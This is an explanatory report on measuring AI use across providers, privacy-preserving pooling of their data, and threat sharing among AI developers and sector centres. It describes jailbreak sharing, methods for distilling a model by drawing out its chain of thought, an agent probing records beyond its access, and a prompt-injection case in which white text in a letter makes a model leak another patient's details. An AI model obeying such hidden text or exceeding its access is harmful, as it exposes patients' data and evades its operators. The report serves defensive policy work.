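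Differences in categories explain part of the spread. Anthropic reports two figures, 35 percent and about a sixth, from samples a few months apart. The larger counts any task that O\*NET lists under a computing or mathematical job, while the smaller counts only conversations that end with code or something similar. Microsoft's 14 percent includes help with analysing Excel data, because its researchers matched their own categories to OpenAI's and Excel analysis fitted the category this figure covers.

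The choice of unit probably matters more. An AI agent repeatedly sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model, which uses up tokens very quickly. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) found that customers' access keys that behaved like agents sent 79 percent of tokens in November 2026. According to a Chinese news summary of the study, 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), the same keys accounted for 54 percent of paid spending but only 21 percent of requests. All three figures are valid measures of how much of the platform's use comes from agents.

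Growth rates have the same problem. Between early January and late November 2026, the number of paid tokens on OpenRouter rose 52-fold while spending rose 8.4-fold, because the average price of a token fell by 84 percent. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter finds AI agents drive most token use on its platform* (2026) reports that Stripe, a payments company, published the study in December, a month after buying OpenRouter. As the owner, Stripe would naturally prefer to emphasize the growth in tokens.

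Counting requests can also distort the mix of tasks. Claude Code splits one coding job into small calls, and Anthropic labels each call as a separate task.

The sources do agree that coding has been moving out of chat windows. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing tasks fell by 18 percent on Claude.ai and rose by 14 percent in Anthropic's API. Counts and colleagues found that programming's share of Copilot Chat use fell during the summer of 2025, and they suspect but have not confirmed that people had switched to dedicated coding tools. Programming surged on OpenRouter, which mostly serves software rather than people typing. Someone with only the chat logs might have concluded that people were losing interest in coding with AI.

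### What surveys add

Surveys can show how many firms use no AI, which a company's logs can't do because they contain only its customers. Chatterji and colleagues note that surveys have broad coverage and record the obstacles that keep firms from adopting AI, but that people remember their own use imperfectly and describe it in less detail than logs provide.

The US Census Bureau has asked firms about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey since 2023. At first it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, so a firm that used a chatbot to write job adverts could truthfully have answered no. Other surveys ask about each business function separately. TechInformed cites a nationally representative US survey in which nearly 60 percent of the firms that used AI used it in only one to three functions. This suggests narrower use than OpenAI's data on ChatGPT Enterprise does, although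 the survey counts functions within firms and OpenAI counts tasks among active users.

Surveys of workers are also hard to compare. Counts and colleagues cite one in which 23 percent of US workers used AI for their job every week in 2024, and a Gallup poll in which 19 percent of employees did so in 2025. The two surveys probably differed in whom they asked and how they worded the question, so a four-point difference is too small to show that weekly use fell. In the same Gallup poll, the share of employees who used AI at work at least a few times a year had doubled since 2023, to 40 percent.

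### What can be added up today

Trends within one company's data are the safest figures to use, as long as the company keeps its method fixed. ChatGPT Enterprise customers generated about seven times as much text in March 2026 as in June 2025. Among customers who had already signed up by June 2025, text output rose about fourfold over the same period. This one company's data is enough to show that existing customers were using the product much more heavily.

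Task categories are also partly comparable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all publish some results in O\*NET's terms, and Counts and colleagues used them to compare Copilot with ChatGPT, but caution that the two companies' classification procedures and prompts differ. Finding out how much this matters would take fairly little work. Each company could run its classifier on the same set of public conversations and publish the labels, so that any disagreement would come from the classifiers rather than from differences between customers.

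Companies mostly publish percentages without the volumes behind them, which makes their figures hard to combine into totals. For example, with work at 46 percent of Claude.ai conversations and about 85 percent of Copilot's, the combined share would be 56 percent if Claude.ai had three times as many conversations as Copilot, and 75 percent if Copilot had three times as many as Claude.ai. Volumes are commercially sensitive. Chatterji and colleagues studied only a random sample of OpenAI's public-company customers to reveal less about the business. Even if the volumes were available, adding them up could double-count requests sent to Claude through OpenRouter.

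The sum would also miss models that people download and run themselves, and much ordinary commercial use. In the original hospital example, the clerk produced a discharge letter with a vendor's program, which called a developer's model on a cloud provider's machines. Anthropic's API figures cover only traffic that comes to it directly, and OpenAI's ChatGPT datasets exclude software that calls its models through the API. Microsoft's study covers only its own chat assistant, and OpenRouter would have a record only if the vendor sent its requests through OpenRouter. The letter would most likely appear in none of these statistics. If a survey reached the hospital, it would record a year's worth of such letters only as a single "yes" to the question of whether the hospital uses AI.

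## Combining several companies' records without exposing them

To count discharge letters across the economy, a monitor would need figures from competing companies that have promised their customers confidentiality. Suppose it wants to publish how often people used AI in health care each month. The companies have to agree on categories and a unit, and remove anything counted twice. Someone then combines the figures, checks that the result doesn't expose a person or a company, and publishes it. Cryptography helps combine and check the figures, but it can't correct mistakes made in the earlier steps, and it makes them harder to find.

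### Agreeing on what to count

Each AI company sorts its conversations by its own scheme, so combining their records requires a common one. One detailed plan is a U.S. Senate bill, the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, which Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced on 30 April. Companies could voluntarily report statistics on AI use to the Department of Labor, which would set broad task categories, such as writing, coding and translation, after public comment. The bill also lists breakdowns by place, age and time, but not by industry, which would be needed for counting AI use in health care.

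The bill uses the "interaction" as its unit but doesn't define it. A chat service might count messages, while a developer whose model runs inside other companies' software might count calls to the model. Converting between the two requires someone who can see both. For example, a vendor whose software writes letters can record the average number of calls per finished letter, and the developer can divide its calls by that number to estimate how many letters were written.

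Even then, several companies will have counted the same letter. Suppose the hospital's vendor produces 1,000 letters in a month and each takes four calls to the model.

| Record holder | What its log counts | Entries | Converted to letters | Counted in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Finished letters | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Developer | Calls to its model | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Cloud provider | Calls that its machines processed | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
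| Sum | | 9,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |

In the last column, only the company that sells the finished product counts the use. If the vendor hasn't joined the pool, the developer reports that vendor's traffic instead. This works as long as the developer knows whose traffic it is, but it may not know if the vendor buys access through an intermediary such as OpenRouter.

The Senate bill has no such rule. Developers, companies that deploy AI and customers with negotiated contracts could all submit figures, so the department might receive the same letter from the vendor, the developer, the cloud provider and the hospital.

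### Giving the tables to a trusted compiler

The simplest way to combine the figures is for every company to send its table to one organisation they all trust. That organisation can remove overlaps and call a company that seems to have reported in thousands instead of units. It can also answer questions nobody thought of at the start, which is important when a monitor wants to trace a faulty model update months later.

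The US government is taking this approach. Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) reports that the Labor Department has signed agreements with technology companies and that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon are among those sharing data. Acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling said the findings would be public. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* proposes that the department also work with developers to agree on standards for sharing anonymised usage statistics.

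Whoever compiles the records has to be trusted, though, and Sonderling told Axios that many people no longer trust the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which would run the scheme in the Senate bill. The bill offers companies legal protections instead. It exempts their submissions from freedom-of-information requests, forbids the department to attribute published figures to a company, accepts only data at least 91 days old, and bars federal agencies from holding a company's refusal to take part against it. According to *Workforce Transparency Act* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have endorsed the bill. They may have little to lose, since a rival learns almost nothing from the share of interactions that fall under "writing".

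Finding an organisation to hold data is harder when the data are more sensitive. In 2013 the city of Boston wanted to measure gender and racial pay gaps from employers' own payrolls. Employers supported the idea but feared lawsuits and commercial damage if their figures leaked (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, *PETs in Practice*, 2024). The organisations that the city's partners asked to hold the data also feared lawsuits. The project stalled until Boston University suggested a way to calculate the pay gaps without anyone holding the data.

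### Adding up numbers that nobody sees

Secure aggregation computes a total from several parties' numbers without revealing any of them. Suppose firms A, B and C had 120,000, 300,000 and 80,000 uses of AI in health care last month. Each pair of firms secretly agrees on a random number, or mask. A and B pick 700,000, A and C pick 250,000, and B and C pick 410,000. In each pair, one firm adds the mask to its figure and the other subtracts it.

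| Firm | True uses | Masks | Number it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120,000 | + 700,000 + 250,000 | 1,070,000 |
| B | 300,000 | − 700,000 + 410,000 | 10,000 |
| C | 80,000 | − 250,000 − 410,000 | −580,000 |
| Sum | 500,000 | 0 | 500,000 |

The compiler receives only the last column. Every mask appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the masks cancel in the sum and the compiler learns the total, 500,000. *DisAgg* (2026) traces the first practical version of this method to a 2017 protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues. Real systems also make the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like a car's mileage counter, so that every masked number is equally likely and its size reveals nothing about the true figure.

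If C drops out after the firms have agreed on the masks, A's and B's numbers add up to 1,080,000, which is meaningless because C's masks are still in it. Protocols designed for thousands of phones include elaborate steps to recover from this. *FederBoost* (2020) assumes that its participants are large organisations that won't drop out halfway, so it can use a much simpler protocol. A pool of AI companies could do the same, or start again if one dropped out.

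Boston's version uses two organisations in place of pairs. Each employer adds huge random numbers to its pay totals and sends the disguised totals to Boston University. The university's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* explains that the random numbers go to an independent party, which reveals only their sum. Subtracting that sum from the combined disguised totals leaves the true combined total. The university and the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which leads the study, could in theory collude to recover the private figures. Himmelsbach and colleagues say reputation and legal liability would keep them from doing so.

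The calculation works, and Boston has used it for about a decade. The 2017 round covered 166,705 employees at 114 companies, about 16 percent of the area's workforce, according to Lapets, Jansen and colleagues' *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows, Research from BU and City Finds* (2026) reports that the gap between women's and men's pay was 12 cents on the dollar in the 2025 round, down from 21 cents in 2023. The 2025 round covered 125,000 employees at 101 organisations, or 11 percent of the workforce. Participation is voluntary, so some of the improvement may come from a change in which employers took part. Neha Gondal, the sociologist who analysed the data, said they couldn't explain why men's pay had fallen.

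Because the inputs are secret, nobody can check them for mistakes. Lapets and colleagues warn that one company's mistake distorts the whole result and often can't be undone. They had a smaller problem in a related project, in which nine companies pooled figures on their spending with minority-owned businesses. One company's number exceeded the software's limit of about 4.3 billion. The team raised the limit during the session, but in doing so learned that the company's figure was at least that large.

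The participants also have to decide on every question before a session starts. If the AI companies' tables had no column for the model version, the monitor couldn't ask about Monday's update afterward. In Boston, the technology itself required few resources. Most of the two years before the first session went into adapting the software for employers without technical staff and persuading them that it was safe.

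A pool could use the same method to measure how much vendors depend on the same models. If every vendor submits a masked count of its uses of each model, the compiler learns the total for each model and can calculate the concentration index without learning which vendors use which models. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2011) proposed a similar method for banks, so that the public could see risk building up across the financial system while each bank kept its positions secret.

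Other methods allow more complicated questions. In *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025), four independent researchers analysed more than 80 million data points at LinkedIn and Dailymotion without access to raw user data. Another approach puts the data in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't inspect. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tested a model inside an enclave in under two hours. But the model was GPT-2, which is small and had long been public, and the test data were also public.

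### What the total gives away

Firm A knows its own figure is 120,000, so when the compiler announces a total of 500,000, A can work out that its two rivals had 380,000 uses between them. If B and C share their figures with each other, they can work out A's exactly. With only two firms in the pool, each can calculate the other's figure from the total, so masking protects neither. Competition law also limits the exchange of such figures.

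Repeated totals reveal more than a single one. Suppose a fourth firm joins next month, the first three firms' counts stay the same, and the total rises to 545,000. Everyone now knows that the newcomer has 45,000 uses. Similarly, if one firm corrects an error and the monitor publishes a revised total, the change reveals the size of that firm's error. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (Baccarini, Blanton and Zou, 2022), which was prompted by the Boston pay studies, measures how much an average reveals about one person's salary, and how much more an adversary learns when the same people appear in several overlapping calculations.

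SCRAM, a system MIT researchers built to pool companies' data on losses from cyberattacks, shows how much a small group can leak. Seven large companies contributed encrypted data on 50 incidents, and each then used its own key to help unlock only the combined result, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. That result showed that three kinds of security failure had each cost more than $1 million in total, and that one of them involved network ports every company said it had blocked. But *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) lists one firm's wrongly formatted data among the problems with the analysis.

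The published totals could also be used to infer sensitive information about individual companies without breaking the encryption. Magrefty showed this in *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis, by treating the totals as constraints and applying linear programming, a standard technique for finding values that satisfy a set of constraints. A pool of frontier AI developers would have about as few members as SCRAM did.

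### Noise protects users better than firms

Differential privacy limits this kind of leak by adding calibrated random noise to a statistic before publication. It guarantees that if two datasets differ only in whether they include one contributor, the probability of any published result differs between them by at most a factor of e^ε (epsilon). A smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0.5 the factor is about 1.65, so the published figure gives only weak evidence about whether that contributor is in the data.

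For a total, the usual noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away evenly on both sides. Its scale is

scale = sensitivity / ε

where the sensitivity is the most that one contributor can change the total. The noise is, on average, as large as the scale.

If each user adds at most 1 to the total and ε is 0.5, the noise scale is 1 / 0.5 = 2. The published figure would land within 6 of the true total of 500,000 about 95 percent of the time. Even if each user could add up to 100, the noise scale would be 200, or 0.04 percent of the total.

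Hiding a whole firm costs far more. Firm B contributes 300,000 uses, which gives a scale of 300,000 / 0.5 = 600,000, more than the total itself. About one time in five, the monitor would have to report a negative number of uses. To bring the average error down to 1 percent, the pool would need 60 million uses, or 200 firms as big as B. (The firms would also have to agree on a maximum contribution beforehand, because a scale calculated from B's true figure would give the figure away.)

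A monitor can protect patients and clerks with almost no loss of accuracy, but the same protection doesn't extend to the firms. With a scale of 2, firm A still learns that its rivals had about 380,000 uses. Magrefty likewise found existing privacy methods inadequate for small groups and proposed two alternatives. One turns a company's number into yes-or-no questions, which the company answers with some random errors. The other publishes summaries of clusters of similar values. Both make the results less precise, and a pool with few members may have to accept less precise results or rely on contracts.

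The protection also weakens with each release. If the same user appears in twelve monthly totals, each with ε = 0.5, the guarantee for the year has an ε of 6 and a factor of about 400. Whoever generates the noise must also be unable to subtract it later. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) covers ways for several parties to generate the noise jointly.

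Massachusetts already combines encryption and noise. It hired Boston University to extend the Boston system statewide under a law that requires employers with at least 100 staff to submit pay data. The platform adds a small amount of noise as part of the encrypted calculation, according to Boston University's *How BU's Cryptographers Made Equity Unhackable*. Mayank Varia, who led the cryptographic work, put participation in the first round at 30 to 40 percent. That is low for a legal requirement, which suggests that fear of exposure was not the only reason employers stayed away.

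Written summaries of AI use need protection too. Anthropic drops small groups of chats, but the title of a large group can still repeat a detail from a single chat. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how such summaries leak private information, explains that there is no limit on how much one chat can influence its group's summary. *Urania* (2025) offers a stricter method. Software extracts keywords from the chats, adds noise to the keyword counts, and gives only the most common keywords to the model that writes the summary, so that model never reads the chats.

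*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system that also keeps the raw data from the company. People's devices upload encrypted records, a model on the server processes them, and the company can inspect only noisy totals. Both systems cover a single provider's users. Several companies could in principle pool such totals, but the Senate bill mentions neither secure aggregation nor differential privacy. It leaves the Labor Department to define acceptable privacy methods through rules and guidance within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

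### Finding the same account at two providers

Totals can't show whether two developers have banned the same fraudster, so the developers have to compare their lists of closed accounts. Neither wants to hand its list to a competitor, especially when some of the people on it may be innocent.

A common shortcut is to exchange hashes. A hash function turns an email address or phone number into a string of fixed length, and the same input always gives the same string. Nobody can calculate the input directly from the string, but anyone can hash guesses and check for matches. A computer with a good graphics card can hash all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers within a minute and look up every string on the list. Older-style internet addresses are even easier because there are only 4.3 billion of them. Adding a secret word to each input before hashing keeps outsiders from doing this, but the two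 developers must use the same word for their hashes to match, so each can still reverse the other's list.

Private set intersection lets two developers find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. In one common version, the first developer turns each account into a number h, raises it to a secret power a, and sends the result to the second developer, which raises it to its own secret power b. They do the same with the second developer's list in the opposite order. Because (hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ, an account on both lists ends up as the same number. The developers use a form of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly reverse these steps without knowing the secret powers, so neither developer can test guesses against the other's list on its own.

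A dishonest developer could still add a thousand guessed addresses to its own list and see which ones match. Limits on list length and the number of comparisons make this harder. The method also finds only exact matches, so it misses a fraudster who gives each provider different details.

When many institutions take part, a match between any two may be too weak a signal. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes a version that reveals an internet address only if enough institutions have seen it. Its use case is a Canadian programme in which 106 universities and other institutions pool network logs to detect attacks. Each institution would learn which of the addresses it had seen passed the threshold, and could then discuss those openly with the others.

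Banks have tested similar methods for fraud. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran trials with 13 banks. In one, banks checked suspicious accounts across borders without exposing customer data. In another, each bank trained a fraud-detection model on its own records and shared what the model had learned, but not the records. The joint model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained at a single bank. However, all ten million transactions were artificial, and the model may do worse on real fraud. Swift planned to use real transactions in a second phase.

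Singapore has a working system for pooling customer information that relies on law rather than encryption. The central bank and six commercial banks launched COSMIC in April 2024 to share information about named customers. Singapore Law Watch's *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched* lists the three risks COSMIC initially covered: shell companies, abuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. A law that took effect with the launch permits the sharing and sets safeguards.

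The central bank said in August 2026 that COSMIC had helped banks identify suspicious networks, file additional reports and close a "significant number" of accounts, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026). The central bank plans to add more banks and more kinds of crime within two years. Closed accounts are an ambiguous measure of success, because they don't show how many of the customers had done anything wrong. Fintech News Singapore reports that the central bank wants to balance wider sharing against "undue de-risking", in which banks drop customers just because they look risky. Private set intersection wouldn't prevent that, since a company that learns of a match privately can still ban the wrong person.

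## Threat sharing among AI developers

Developers need an agreement to share information before they can compare lists of banned accounts. In March 2025, every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed the main agreement of this kind, a voluntary deal to share information about attacks, weaknesses and dangerous abilities specific to the most capable AI models. Members don't share data on normal use, so the agreement provides only a small part of what a shared monitor would need.

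### Six members and nine permitted uses

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Publications* page, which has entries up to the end of July 2026, lists no newer member. The Forum's executive director named the same six companies to a US House subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The six do not include SpaceXAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer.

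The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws in a model, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) or poisoned training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who may be behind an attack, how it works and which technical traces it leaves.
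- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Information about capabilities of concern is probably the most sensitive of these to share, because a company that describes what its model can do also shows competitors how good the model is.

The Forum's agreement almost certainly does not cover the faulty update in the hospital example, which made a model drop the last item of a list and so left a medicine out of a discharge letter. The members designed the agreement for major risks to national security and public safety. However, the Forum's definition of a vulnerability includes flaws that compromise a model's "intended functionality", which would cover the update if read literally.

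Recipients may use shared information only for the nine purposes that the Frontier Model Forum published in May 2026: threat detection, incident response, safeguards, model evaluations, vulnerability assessments, monitoring for misuse, safety research, internal safety policies and the safe development of models. The last of these lets a company train its model on synthetic examples based on a rival's warning, provided the aim is to close a known safety gap. This limit looks hard to enforce, because a company could use the same difficult hacking tasks to test whether a model is dangerous or to help make it better at hacking.

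The Forum spent about a year with its members' experts and lawyers defining the scope and the legal protections. It says the resulting system keeps exchanges confidential, protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law. Its public accounts don't cover who at each company can see what is shared, whether recipients learn which company sent it, or what happens to a member that breaks the rules for using the material.

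### From one company's jailbreak to another's safeguard

The Forum tried out threat sharing before the agreement existed, helping to notify researchers at other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models. It hasn't described what those researchers then did, but its published rules are detailed enough to work out how a finding could pass between firms today. Suppose Anthropic's testers find a wording that makes Claude answer questions about a dangerous pathogen.

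1. Anthropic checks that the finding is in scope. A jailbreak is a vulnerability, and biological weapons are among the risks that the agreement covers.
2. It shares the finding through the Forum's channel. Members can send the prompts themselves as well as descriptions, and they have already exchanged collections of jailbreaks.
3. OpenAI tries the wording on its own models, which the rules allow as a vulnerability assessment.
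4. If the wording works, OpenAI can train the model to refuse it, or adjust the filters that screen requests and answers.
5. OpenAI adds the wording to its safety tests, so that it can check whether the next model has the same weakness.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes in biology or cybersecurity. In May, the Forum said the shared information had led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms.

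It has not published a case that traces shared information through to its effect. It also hasn't disclosed how many items members shared, which companies contributed them, how quickly recipients responded, how many safeguards changed, or whether attacks succeeded less often afterwards. It has listed no later progress report, and the claims of success all come from a body that its members support. Outsiders therefore can't tell how useful the exchange is, though it may well be useful, since one company's warning could save five others the work of finding the same vulnerability.

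As a fairly simple test, members could record whether each shared jailbreak worked on their own models when they received it and again 30 days later. If 100 jailbreaks worked on the models of an average of three of the other five companies at first, and one a month later, the Forum could publish those two averages without revealing any prompts. Some of the improvement would have happened without sharing, because companies also find holes by themselves, but the figures would still be more informative than the phrase "concrete improvements".

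### Why one company can't see a whole copying campaign

The members have also used the Forum to counter companies that distil competitors' models without permission. Distilling a model means training another model on its outputs to copy its abilities. Developers often do this with their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from February 2026, describes several methods of copying an AI model. The most valuable material for copiers is the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers usually hide the full version, so copiers write prompts that draw it out. They may also ask the model to correct a draft chain of thought, or to grade an answer and explain the grade. A more elaborate method is to train a separate program to tell the two models' answers apart, then train the copy until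 the program no longer can. The safety concern is that a copy can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards.

Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Senate in April that there was strong evidence that Chinese AI companies were using distillation to extract abilities from American models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes catching one of these companies, MiniMax, in the middle of a campaign. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

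Anthropic didn't sell access to Claude in China, so copiers went through resellers that ran large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests, according to SecurityBrief UK. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them.

This is hard to spot because the requests can be spread over many accounts. Suppose a copier wants 3 million answers and uses 20,000 accounts. That comes to 150 answers per account, or five a day for a month, which is less than many office workers ask for. The campaign becomes visible only when someone notices that the accounts share payment cards, internet addresses or oddly similar prompts.

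One developer may have too few of the resellers' accounts to notice them. The resellers offered other companies' models as well as Claude, and they reached Claude partly through outside cloud platforms. A payment card that OpenAI has banned might therefore still buy access to Claude, while a cloud provider holds the billing records for a third group of accounts. The Forum is well suited to this problem because its members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all run large cloud platforms.

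Pooled records don't settle who is guilty, though, because all these methods also have harmless uses, as the Forum's brief stresses. A university may want a model to explain its grading, and a company choosing between AI suppliers will send the same questions to all of them. Two developers who receive identical prompts therefore have reason to look more closely, but not enough evidence to justify a ban.

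### What the members can discuss

In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, but it is consistent with Anthropic's statement in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities.

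Two months later, Meserole described tighter limits on cooperation than the word "unite" suggests. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) is a lightly edited transcript of the hearing on 4 June. Meserole told the subcommittee that the information needed to counter distillation was spread among many companies. He said antitrust law had made the Forum cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. He also said, "We have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

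The two accounts are compatible. Describing a reseller's accounts to a competitor helps the competitor detect copying, but it isn't a joint response, as agreeing to cut off the reseller would be. Meserole also spoke only for the Forum, whose members can act alone. At the same hearing, Sandra Joyce of Google said her company had taken down IPIDEA, a residential proxy network, in January. Such networks hide the origin of traffic by sending it through home internet connections. Joyce said the takedown had disrupted more than 500 groups, and she listed distillation among their uses of the network.

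Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, especially about distillation. In support, he said that foreign models used to trail leading American ones by about 12 to 18 months, and that the gap had shrunk to perhaps four to six months as a network of services for distilling American models grew. He thought the two trends were related. They may be, but the timing alone doesn't show how much of the catching up came from copying rather than the foreign companies' own research. The members would also gain commercially from slower competitors, so lawmakers should want better evidence before they loosen any rules.

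### An open alternative that was still a proposal

On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group started by the chipmaker NVIDIA, proposed a much broader scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents the draft as a request for comments, meant to start a public discussion about how organisations could learn confidentially from AI security incidents.

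Muncaster (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that more than 120 organisations backed the SAFE initiative. They would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and SAFE would promptly notify anyone affected. Reviewers would then examine everything around the failure, including the model, its tools, the monitoring, the people involved and the suppliers. SAFE could turn the findings into tests, detection rules and guidance for others to reuse.

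Near misses matter because failures by AI agents don't fit the usual way of reporting software flaws. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Muncaster that when a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have, there is no patch to issue and no vulnerability number to publish. In the hospital example, the vendor's agent might try to open another hospital's records and fail. Nobody would be harmed, and the vendor would have no obvious place to report the attempt. The vendor can't join the Forum's exchange, but SAFE might take the report.

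SAFE was not yet operating in September. Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) still described it as proposed, and Techzine wrote about what people expected it to do. By then NVIDIA had stepped back so that the Linux Foundation could be the Alliance's neutral host.

| | Forum's exchange | SAFE, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Six large AI companies | Organisations across the AI industry; more than 120 backed the plan |
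| Subject | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | AI security incidents and near misses |
| Who learns from it | Members, though the Forum plans to share some tools more widely | Affected organisations first, then potentially anyone who can use the guidance |
| Control | A non-profit that its members support | Independent governance, with no single vendor in control of the findings |
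| Figures on ordinary use | No | Not among the draft principles |
| Status | Members have shared information since 2025 | A proposal in September 2026 |

A small group can keep secrets more easily than a large one. Suppose each member has a 1 percent chance of leaking a working jailbreak in a given year, independently of the others. With six members, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6 percent. With 120 members, it is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70 percent. Sending working jailbreaks to every member of SAFE would therefore be risky, but the draft doesn't require that. SAFE could keep the original reports confidential and distribute only the defences. Members of the Forum can exchange the dangerous material, but a software vendor or hospital outside the Forum has to wait for whatever its members decide to pass on.

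### Two companies and a government

On 5 December 2026, two Forum members, Anthropic and OpenAI, published a joint statement that did not mention the Forum (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said that while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

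Both companies said they were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics, by the first half of 2027. They had expected this to take several years.

A model that can find such weaknesses seems to fit the Forum's definition of a capability of concern. The statement doesn't reveal whether Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta received a warning, although all four would presumably want to know whether their own models could do the same. They may have received one privately.

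Speed and secrecy are good reasons for two companies to deal directly with a government, but the public disclosure went badly. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, called it messy and confusing. Neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or explained whether the weaknesses broke them completely. People online speculated that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The companies also had to explain that the weaknesses were unrelated to papers Anthropic had just published on another kind of cryptography.

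The case does show that two reports can reveal more than one. A single company that finds a weakness may have been lucky or unusually skilled, but if two find weaknesses separately within months, a third developer could plausibly do so too, perhaps in another country. The government received both reports, so it could draw that conclusion before the public could. It could also check whether the two companies had found the same weaknesses, which the statement doesn't make clear.

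### What a narrow exchange gives up

The Forum keeps its scope narrow so that the staff who fix a particular problem get the information they need and keep taking part. Meserole likewise urged Congress to focus on "signal rather than volume". This is convincing for jailbreaks. There is also a good reason to keep usage figures out of the exchange, since six rivals would probably invite more antitrust trouble by showing one another how much business each does in every industry than by sharing jailbreaks.

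Even a threat exchange needs some data on normal use. Suppose a developer has 10 million ordinary accounts, and a pattern of prompts matches all 20,000 accounts in a copying network. If one ordinary account in 1,000 also matches, the developer will flag 10,000 innocent customers, a third of all flagged accounts. If one in 100 matches, it will flag 100,000 innocent customers, five-sixths of the total. The same warning could therefore be useful at one company and harmful at another where many more ordinary customers match the pattern. Members could deal with part of this problem by attaching to each warning the share of their ordinary accounts that match it, without having to reveal how many accounts they have.

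The exchange also can't measure trends. As with incident reports, a rise in shared jailbreaks is hard to interpret without knowing how much testing the companies did and how many people tried to break the models. And no number of jailbreak reports would show that hospitals and banks had come to depend on the same model, or that it was making small mistakes in both.

Broadening the Forum's exchange to include such figures would probably weaken the part that seems to work. It makes more sense to collect the figures separately, for example through the Labor Department's agreements with technology companies, or through the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

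## Sector information-sharing centres and government hubs

A hospital can't join the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, but it can join an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). Each ISAC lets the operators of one essential service, such as health care, banking or water, warn one another about attacks. The US government has planned since July 2025 to set up an ISAC for AI. Sector ISACs are in regular contact with the hospitals and banks where a hijacked model would do damage, but they collect warnings rather than figures on how members use AI.

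### How a warning travels

Suppose a hospital receives a referral letter with an instruction hidden in white text. When the clerk's program reads the letter, the model follows the instruction and copies another patient's details into its reply. If the hospital belongs to Health-ISAC, the centre for health care, a warning might travel like this:

1. The hospital sends in the hidden text, the address the letter came from and a description of what the model did. It also chooses a label that limits who may see the report.
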